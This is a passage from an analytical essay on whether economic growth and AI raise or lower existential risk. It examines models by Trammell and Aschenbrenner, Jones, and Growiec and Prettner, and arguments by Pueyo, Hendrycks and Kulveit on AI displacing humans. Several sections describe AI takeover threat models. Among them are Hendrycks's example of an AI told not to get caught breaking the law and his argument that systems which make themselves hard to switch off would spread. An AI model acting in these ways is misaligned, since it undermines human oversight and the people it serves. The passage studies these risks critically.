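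The planner would achieve this by cutting consumption by a further 43% for as long as the faster growth lasted. It is hard to imagine a government doing this in peacetime. The calculation also assumes that one sacrifice protects against several inventions at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is reasonable for monitoring waste water for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. It is not reasonable for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. In their illustration, people don't start giving up consumption until about 2049. Before then, the ordinary rule applies, and any ζ above 1 makes faster growth more dangerous.

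### Consumption or technology?

According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a "time of perils", a short period of unusual danger for humanity. But he objects that the early model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. In that model, a world that consumes less is automatically safer. This is roughly true for carbon emissions but not for an engineered virus, because knowing how to make one is just as dangerous if everybody lives frugally.

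Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, and it partly does. In this model, technology now raises the risk directly, and giving up consumption can mean paying inspectors or leaving a discovery unused. But the model still requires β to be larger than α, which means people must be able to pay for protection against each advance out of what that advance earns them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if people can't do this, only a fall in consumption towards zero would prevent a catastrophe, and the speed of growth makes no difference.

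Nobody has measured α or β for existential risk. The condition clearly held for CFCs, since the substitutes cost little compared with the value of refrigeration. Bostrom's hypothetical case of easily made nuclear weapons is harder. His Panopticon would reduce consumption only a little, but the model leaves out its main drawbacks, which are lost freedom and the danger of permanent tyranny. Even a society that could easily afford such protection might therefore have good reasons to refuse it.

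### Rivals

Carl Shulman, who has long worked on existential risk, thinks the model gets the cause of risky choices wrong. Quoted by a commenter in a copy of the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner treats policy as a decision the whole world makes together, weighing consumption against danger. Real governments often accept danger because they fear their rivals, and they may do so however rich they are.

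Greater wealth might not make a state more cautious in an arms race, because it would have more to lose from defeat as well as from extinction. Suppose a state values its future at v and believes that losing the race would destroy a share L of that value. Hurrying raises its chance of winning by q and the chance that everyone dies by p. The state gains qLv and loses pv, so it will hurry whenever qL is greater than p, regardless of v. If hurrying raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and defeat would destroy half the value of its future, the state will accept an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the risk of extinction.

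The history of nuclear weapons fits Shulman's account better than the Kuznets curve. America was the world's richest country when it built the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. The global stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, after four decades in which both superpowers grew much richer. It has since fallen to around 12,000. The fall came with arms treaties and the end of the Cold War, and much of it happened while Russia's economy was shrinking.

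Even without an arms race, each country has a reason to spend too little on preventing extinction. A country with 4% of the world's people pays the whole cost of its own precautions, but only about 4% of the people those precautions save are its citizens. Most of the benefit goes to other countries, as it does when a country cuts carbon dioxide. Rich countries cleaned up the air in their own cities much sooner than they began to cut carbon dioxide.

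Growth might still make rivalry less dangerous. Better satellites make treaties easier to verify, and prosperous trading partners may have less to fight about. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory have made nuclear war less likely. These effects are plausible, but they depend on particular technologies and relations between states, not on people's growing willingness to pay for safety, which produces the Kuznets curve.

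### A planner who acts in time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they make demanding assumptions about their planner. In one of their examples, safety policy improves on a fixed timetable instead of responding to events. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² as policy gets steadily stricter. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the total hazard is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1.

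With the hazard rate multiplied by 0.1, the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 18% if k = 0.5, but a catastrophe is eventually certain if k = 1.5. Policy is the same in both cases, but it can't keep up with the faster technology. For example, a treaty may take ten years to negotiate whether the economy is growing by 2% or by 20%.

They argue that slowing technology can lower total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. But they also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by the cost-benefit standards they apply to other things. If so, the planner doesn't yet exist, and the argument depends on growth to create one. Wealth may make voters want more safety without giving their governments the competence or cooperation to provide it.

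### Does AI meet the conditions for danger?

The economics writer James Pethokoukis applied the paper to AI in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, and concluded that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." He reasons that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. Hurrying helps if the danger comes from the years between the steps, but not if it comes from the steps themselves.

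In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, alongside work in a frontier virology laboratory. So by their own classification, at least part of the danger from AI belongs to the steps. The crucial question is then whether haste makes each step riskier, and Aschenbrenner has more or less said that it does. Pethokoukis reports that Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness*, his long 2024 essay on AI, that extreme risks would arise if international competition led countries to race through a rapid improvement in machine intelligence. Companies that test a system for a month instead of a year will probably miss more of its faults. This suggests a ζ above 1, though nobody has measured it.

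The result that speed lowers risk also requires technology to accelerate as a whole, with protective inventions arriving sooner along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it doesn't cover speeding up some technologies and not others, and they think that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering diseases may well work better than changing the speed of everything. Investment in AI accelerates one technology. It may speed up the rest too, but it needn't speed up attack and defence equally. The reader who worried about the first hundred years also asked, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, what happens if safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe general AI. In that case, faster progress might produce the unsafe kind first.

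Policy is also more likely to fall behind. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into a law in force, and in that time OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wealth won't help much either if the danger arrives soon. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double, so people who face a dangerous AI within a few years will have roughly today's incomes when they decide how to respond. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, people would get rich much faster, but probably only after companies had built AI systems that do most of the economy's work.

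So AI plausibly meets several of the conditions under which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration raises risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also consider a case in which AI does nothing to reduce the danger. In that case, faster growth makes extinction more likely.

The time argument still has some force, because AI might help to prevent wars and pandemics, and every year of delay would postpone that help. At the yearly risk of 0.1% in the paper's example, ten years carry a risk of about 1%. Even if AI would have removed all of that risk at once, delaying AI by ten years would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the extinction risk from AI's arrival by more than that. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, the reduction would have to be about five points.

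## How great a risk of extinction would faster growth be worth?

Even if faster growth does nothing to prevent extinction, a society might accept a small risk of disaster in return for great wealth, just as people accept a small chance of death when they drive to work. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how large a chance of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI made the economy grow much faster. His answer ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on his assumptions.

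### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g and brings a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. When the planner switches it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at its new level for ever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the start.

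Another year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v is less than g, where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, this is $250,000 a year, about six times what an average American consumes, so v starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and extra time to enjoy what they have matters more.

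If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Rise in consumption before v reaches 10 | Years of running AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
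| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones says he made both risk figures up. Nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so under logarithmic utility the model doesn't settle whether to run AI for 40 years or not at all.

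Jones also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In the case that changes most, the planner then runs AI for 15 years instead of 37. In another case, the planner no longer runs it at all. The post also models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth, but in the best case it raises the value of the future by about 3%.

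*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. This isn't a serious problem for the calculation, since anyone who thinks the harm unlikely can use a smaller δ.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones gives the planner a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept for each of three possible rewards.

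| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth only slightly more risk than 10% growth, but doubling life expectancy is worth much more. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live, and an extra year doesn't lose its value as an extra television does.

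Most of the 29% comes from the lower death rate. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. A steady benefit that lasts for ever is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its annual value. If AI halves the death rate, the discount for deaths falls to 0.5%, and the same benefit is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times its annual value. A 75% chance of 67 is worth as much as a certain 50, so the planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer.

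But this assumes that people who don't accept the dangerous AI now will never live longer. If ordinary medical research would halve the death rate 20 years later anyway, AI would only bring the gain forward, and by the same calculation the acceptable risk of extinction would be about 8% instead of 25%. Narrow AI that helps to find drugs might shorten the wait further. Longer lives therefore justify a risk of extinction only to the extent that safer research can't provide them.

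### How fast AI might make the economy grow

Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Growiec and Prettner expect that AI able to do all economically valuable work could raise growth to 20% or 30% a year. Machines now need people to direct them, so each machine added without more people raises output by less than the one before. If machines could do all the work, including the thinking, firms could expand just by adding computers and robots. Output would then grow about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown by 20% to 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume that neither energy nor other equipment would limit this growth. They also think people would have to hand over the important decisions, because human managers would slow growth down. In their model, therefore, people can't have the fastest growth without risking extinction.

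According to the effective altruist post, the researcher Tom Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance that, before 2100, growth would exceed 30% a year for at least ten years. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) is more doubtful about the speed. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through 150 years of automation. When production needs many different tasks, the ones hardest to improve hold back the rest. Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

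How much this disagreement matters depends on γ. In Growiec and Prettner's results with a 3% discount rate, raising AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk of extinction from 9% to 53% under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but by only about 0.2 percentage points when γ is 1.5.

### Growiec and Prettner's tiny risks

Growiec and Prettner's planner compares two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, but with probability p the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. If W₀ is the total discounted wellbeing in the first future and W_A is the total in the second if all goes well, the planner is indifferent between the two when p = 1 − W₀/W_A. Growiec and Prettner also consider slower ways for an AI-run economy to fail.

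With a 3% discount rate, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 45% when risk aversion (the same quantity as γ) is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and 0.001% when it is 2. One passage in the paper gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and the paper's later discussion agrees with the table.

The figures fall so steeply because utility has an upper bound when risk aversion is above 1. At 1.5, a person's wellbeing is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. This stays below 2 however large C becomes. Someone already at 99% of this maximum can gain only about 1% more from any amount of growth, so growth is not worth much more than a 1% risk of extinction to them. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so enough growth can justify almost any risk.

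The acceptable risk therefore depends on how near the maximum people already are. Growiec and Prettner give no figure for current consumption, C₀, but their results imply one. At a risk aversion of 1.5, their formulas reduce to p = 20.25 / (33.33 × √C₀ − 5.56). A C₀ of about 47,000 gives their result of 0.28%, and also reproduces their results for risk aversions of 1 and 2.

A C₀ of 47,000 can't be right if C₀ is consumption as a multiple of the survival minimum. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would be consuming 47,000 times the minimum only if a person could survive on less than a dollar a year. Perhaps 47,000 is a figure in dollars that was never divided by the minimum. With a minimum of $800 a year, a little over $2 a day, C₀ would be 50.

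One can also choose C₀ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones's papers do. By contrast, with C₀ at 47,000 and a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American.

| Current consumption, C₀ | Acceptable risk at risk aversion 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times the minimum, as the published results imply | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
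| 50 times the minimum | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Whatever makes a year of life worth six years of consumption | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

At a risk aversion of 1.5, they find that the planner would accept certain extinction in return for 30% growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. The same correction, setting C₀ to 50, reduces that minimum to about 82 years.

Growiec and Prettner are right that stronger curvature greatly lowers the acceptable risk. They also conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would almost never develop such an AI unless it was nearly certain to be safe, but this conclusion depends heavily on the implausible value of C₀. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the published figures, a planner with a risk aversion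 of 1.5 would reject either risk. With the corrected figures, the same planner would accept a 5% risk, and the decision at 10% would depend on the value chosen for C₀. The model therefore supports caution much less strongly than the paper suggests.

### How much to spend on safety

So far the planner can only take or refuse the risk, but people can also spend money to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner find that, under logarithmic utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With C₀ at 50, the figure is still about 75%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it is like waiting seven years for the boom.

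In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values an American life at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of GDP a year, provided the spending reduces the risk. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. He counts only people already alive, so his argument doesn't rely on concern for distant generations.

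He then builds a model in which spending reduces the risk imperfectly, and finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. In 10 million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk is small or spending hardly reduces it.

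These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In his main case the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of it. So about $85,000 per American buys a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return about 40 cents each, so the planner should spend nothing. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety seem to cost a tenth of what it does.

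This doesn't refute the case for spending more than people do now. Nobody knows whether removing a quarter of the risk would take a year's GDP. Because so little has been tried, the first few billion dollars might achieve far more than that assumption implies. In his slides, Jones suggests spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. That is about $300 per American, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 33,000. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

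### Whose lives the planner is risking

These models give future generations little weight. At a discount rate of 3%, the next hundred years make up 95% of the value of a steady benefit that lasts forever. Everything after the 196th year counts for only 0.28% of the total, so Growiec and Prettner's planner treats certain extinction in 196 years as no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today.

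A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less cautious. If it falls from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's table drops from 0.28% to 0.08% at a risk aversion of 1.5. Under logarithmic utility, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because wealth has more time to grow without limit. Growiec and Prettner say that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk. This is true of their results for a risk aversion of 1 or less, but mostly false for higher values. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI doubles life expectancy.

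*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a planner who expects extinction from one cause has less reason to prevent it from another, because the chance that humanity will die out anyway is a reason to discount the future. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces a 10% chance of death in both cases, but extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and Jones accepts that people who think it worse would choose lower limits on the risk.

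The calculation also leaves out consent. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, Jones's rule implies that a person with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much, because poorer people have more to gain if the growth reaches them. But nobody can choose a personal level of extinction risk, so any decision to proceed forces the risk on people who would refuse it. The planner adds everyone's wellbeing together, which assumes that a large enough gain for some people can justify risking the lives of others without their agreement. Jonas denied that anyone has the right to gamble with humanity's existence in this way.

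No such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few heads of AI companies may make the decision, that their business success suggests unusually low risk aversion, and that competition may push them to go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a race, where a planner would count both developers' losses from a catastrophe. If an AI has a 90% chance of working safely and costs nothing to deploy, the planner would want the prize to be worth at least 22% of what one developer stands to lose. A developer who counted only their own loss would need 11%. Neither calculation includes losses to the rest of humanity.

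Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research, since AI companies don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else. The tax would make hurrying more expensive, and the research could be useful. But the tax wouldn't change how much risk the companies' leaders were willing to take. In Jones's first model, a founder with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while a person with a γ of 2 would accept at most 4%.

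## Could an economy run by AI keep growing while humans die out?

Jones's planner can refuse a machine that is too dangerous, but a competitive economy has no planner. Some critics think such an economy could displace people without anyone choosing that result. Once firms had replaced their workers with cheaper machines, the economy might keep growing while people died out. These critics have to explain how the people who own the machines and make the laws would lose control of both.

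### Butler's horses

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in *The Press* and signed "Cellarius", applied Darwin's new theory to machinery. He argued that machines evolve because people keep and improve on the ones that serve them best, and that they evolve much faster than animals. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, and would one day be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

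He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones until they could reproduce by themselves. He noticed that people had an interest in bringing that about. He recommended destroying every machine at once, and said that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

Butler was at least half joking in the letter, but he had found the condition the argument depends on. Domestic animals stay numerous, if not always comfortable, while their owners need them. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Owners had nothing against the animals but stopped breeding them once tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

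### Pueyo's firms

In his thought experiment, Pueyo describes how an economy might come to treat people as Americans treated horses. He supposes that engineers have built superintelligent AI and have solved the technical problem of making it pursue the goals they give it. He also supposes that governments support markets and otherwise leave them alone. In such an economy, he argues, the firms that grow fastest come to dominate, whatever their managers personally want. Growth depends mainly on retained earnings, the money a firm keeps after paying everyone else. For all firms together, these are:

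RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the value of what the firms produce from natural resources R, labour L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines. F also depends on the state of the environment. The table explains the other terms, with made-up numbers for an economy whose output is 100.

| Term | Meaning | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Output | 100 | 100 |
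| w·L | Wages | 60 | 0 |
| i·K | Dividends and interest paid to households | 15 | 0 |
| δ·K | Replacing worn-out capital | 12 | 40 |
| g | Net taxes | 8 | 5 |
| RE | Retained earnings | 5 | 55 |

Wages are the largest cost, so a firm that can cut them grows faster. Pueyo thinks people might remain cheaper than machines for some jobs, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas machines use scarce ones. In that case, wages would fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, and increasingly skilful advertising would keep people addicted to both working and buying. If machines were cheaper for everything, wages would fall to zero, as in the table.

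Payments to owners are a cost too. Suppose two firms start at the same size and both earn 10% a year on their capital, but one pays half its earnings to its owners while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the firm that pays its owners will have only about 9% of their combined capital. Pueyo therefore expects firms without effective owners, or firms owned by other firms, to outcompete those that pay households. Taxes would shrink to whatever governments could negotiate, and governments would spend much of the money on surveillance and coercion.

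The numbers in the table balance without consumers, which answers the objection that firms can't sell anything if nobody has an income. With people, households buy 75 of the 100 units of output. Without them, firms buy 95 units from each other, 40 to replace old equipment and 55 to expand, and governments buy the remaining 5. Pueyo writes that this demand "would serve no purpose", but statisticians would still record very fast growth.

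The step about dividends is the weakest. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, has paid no dividend since 1967, yet its shareholders have become extremely rich because they own the firm that kept the earnings and can sell their shares for money. Retained earnings make people poor only if they stop owning the firm. That would take a change in the law, or a failure to enforce it, and competition between firms can't cause either without help from politics.

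### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, whether or not they are alive. AI systems already meet these conditions, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy the ones that work.

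Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that are, in effect, selfish. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Systems that gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off will also last longer. None of this requires selfish intentions, just as a cuckoo needs none to lay its eggs in another bird's nest. Some developers may build perfectly considerate systems, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

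According to a simplified form of the Price equation, which he cites, a trait spreads only if systems that have more of it leave more copies. If copies are exact, the average of the trait changes in each generation by Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z measures the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 10% of AI systems cut legal corners. If companies copy these systems 5% more often than others in each generation, the systems' share reaches 94% after 100 generations. If fines and lost customers make companies copy them 5% less often, it falls to about 0.1%.

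Selection by itself doesn't favour selfishness towards people. Dogs became friendlier under selection because people chose which ones to breed. In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, users gave up Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and got better browsers. He replies that a product can spread by only appearing useful, and that people will gradually let AI do the choosing. His reply is plausible where harm is hard to see or falls on somebody other than the buyer. His argument is therefore much stronger for an economy in which AI systems buy from and copy one another than for today's, in which people still do most of the choosing.

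### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a longer account of how people might stop making the choices in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without people. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even an ideology that harms its followers needs enough of them alive to spread it.

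AI could remove each of these dependencies. Companies that insist on close human supervision will be slower than those that don't. People will invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear them. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to keep it in the others, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising.

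Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and more and more of its activity has nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Only absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom they quote, puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50%, with the last people most likely dying in the 2040s. This is his personal estimate, and Kulveit and his colleagues make no claim nearly as confident.

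Rising wages might not show that workers are safe. In one simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that are left. Wages then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

### People who own capital

One reply is that people own the machines, so as labour earns less and capital earns more, the owners can live on their capital income. Philip Trammell and other growth economists usually model AI this way, and so does Nick Bostrom, who argued that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would be a fortune.

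Dilution alone would take a long time to hurt the owners. Suppose firms that belong to nobody hold 1% of the world's capital, earn 30% a year and reinvest it all. People hold the other 99% and earn the same return, but consume 2 percentage points of it, so their capital grows by 28% a year. The ownerless firms would take almost 300 years to catch up, and growth that fast would hit physical limits long before then.

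Pueyo replies to Bostrom that a person could have ten times today's income and still go hungry if food became a hundred times more expensive. This could happen if computing and online services grew enormously while food still depended on scarce land, because firms would bid up food prices. The argument is good when applied to people who own no land, but landowners would gain from the same rise in prices as long as courts protected their titles.

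Most people own very little, though. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth. For them, the reply about capital depends on somebody else sharing. The rich also have some reason to worry. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost its power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, and many of their descendants are still rich, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than extinction.

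### Comparative advantage

Economists also reply that people will always have work, even if machines do everything better, because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 reports or 100 chairs in an hour, and a person can produce one report or one chair. For each chair it makes, the AI gives up 10 reports, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI writes reports, the person makes chairs, and they trade.

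This is correct, but it doesn't determine how much the person earns. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, competition brings the price of a chair down to one cent, and the person earns one cent an hour. If the same hour costs $2,000 because chips are scarce, a chair sells for $20 and the person earns $20 an hour. In 2024 Noah Smith used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI became, but his argument depends on computing power staying scarce. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to expand it.

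Trade also benefits people only if they can live on what they earn. Comparative advantage guarantees that people could do something useful for an AI economy, but their wages might not cover their food. A horse in 1950, for example, could still pull a cart and would surely have been worth hiring at some price, but that price didn't cover its hay.

### Law and politics

The most important objection to Pueyo is that people, unlike horses, have property and votes. He acknowledges that his scenario leaves out politics. Rich countries now collect an average of about a third of their output in taxes. A government that took even a small share of an economy growing by 30% a year could soon support everyone in comfort.

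Pueyo also considers milder versions, in which governments try to secure people a share. He thinks they would struggle, because global competition makes it hard for any country to take power back from markets, and because nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software. He compares people living on the profits of machines to parasites, which survive their high death rates only by breeding intensively. The comparison is weak. Pensioners and children also live on what others produce, and they survive because other people want them to and the law protects them.

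A more serious answer from Kulveit and his colleagues is that if the state supports everyone, people will depend entirely on it when it no longer needs them. They compare this to countries that live on oil money, whose rulers often govern without their citizens' consent because they don't need their taxes. But Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were already strong. Even so, Norway's government needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has tested whether democracy can last when the state needs no human officials, soldiers or taxpayers.

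In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the people who would resist as society slid towards catastrophe. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and so ruin it. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

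This is right but incomplete. Bloomington's resolution for a moratorium on general AI, which nobody has built, is a small example of such resistance. But Kulveit and his colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that it will be hard, because a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and they propose several ways to strengthen it. Conflict also doesn't always help people, since two states that feared each other might hand more of their armies to AI, and sooner. Jedlička says only that the future has more possible outcomes than these scenarios allow, which makes extinction by displacement less certain but doesn't exclude it.

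### From poverty to extinction

If people lost control of the economy, humanity would go extinct only if every one of them died. Keeping people alive would take a small share of a large economy's resources. The food that 8 billion people eat provides a little under 1 terawatt of power, compared with the 20 terawatts that humanity now uses. Growing that food takes far more energy in sunlight, and crops alone take up about 12% of the world's land, so people would compete with machines mainly for land. Some people could also survive by farming poor land that firms didn't want, as the poorest farmers do now.

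An AI-run economy could reach these people too, by heating the planet. When people run the economy, waste heat is unlikely to kill everyone, because they would have to keep building power stations while the heat killed them. Machines could keep building, since they can work at temperatures that no human body survives. If energy use grew by 30% a year from today's level, waste heat would make large regions too hot for people in about 27 years, and the planet would begin to lose its water five years after that. Displacement could therefore turn the exhaustion argument from one about collapse into one about extinction.

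The path is physically possible, but only if every earlier step has gone wrong. People would have to lose the power to limit energy use, and the AI systems in charge would have to be indifferent to whether anyone survived. Energy use would also have to sustain an unprecedented rate of growth, and slower growth would leave more time to stop it.

### Growth as the wrong target

A target that leaves something out can produce this kind of indifference even in a well-behaved machine. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an AI that maximises a proxy, meaning a measure that covers only some of the things people value. They proved that if everything people value draws on the same limited resources, a strong enough optimiser drives whatever the proxy omits to its minimum.

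Suppose people need two goods, wellbeing is the square root of their product, and there are 100 units of resources. At first each good gets 20 units and 60 are unused, so wellbeing is 20. An AI that maximizes only the first good puts the unused resources into it. That good rises to 80 and wellbeing doubles to 40, so the first good seems to work as a proxy for wellbeing. But after that, the AI can increase the first good only by taking resources from the second. It ends with 100 units of the first and none of the second, and wellbeing falls to zero.

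This could explain why output has been a fairly good guide to wellbeing so far but might stop being one. Output grew partly by bringing idle resources into use, and firms needed healthy, educated workers to produce it. In an economy that runs without workers, feeding people would no longer add to output. Growiec and Prettner note that the omitted good might survive until somebody invents a way to produce without it. AI that replaces all labour would be such an invention.

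The theorem is about a single powerful optimiser, but nobody is maximising world output. Governments pursue several goals at once, and people use courts and parliaments to defend many of the goods that GDP leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can avoid the bad result if they keep correcting the proxy as the AI works. The danger is greatest if someone gives an AI a narrow target and then can't change it.

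Growiec and Prettner expand this into a list of five ways an economy could fail people after AI takes over its main decisions.

| Failure | What goes wrong | When people die |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't care about humans | It spends all resources on something else | At once |
| The goal is too narrow | It omits something people need, such as fresh water | Once the AI can do without producing it |
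| The goal is too wide | It includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug | Once the deadly thing exists |
| Side effects of growth mount up | The yearly risk rises with consumption and nothing reduces it | At an unpredictable time |
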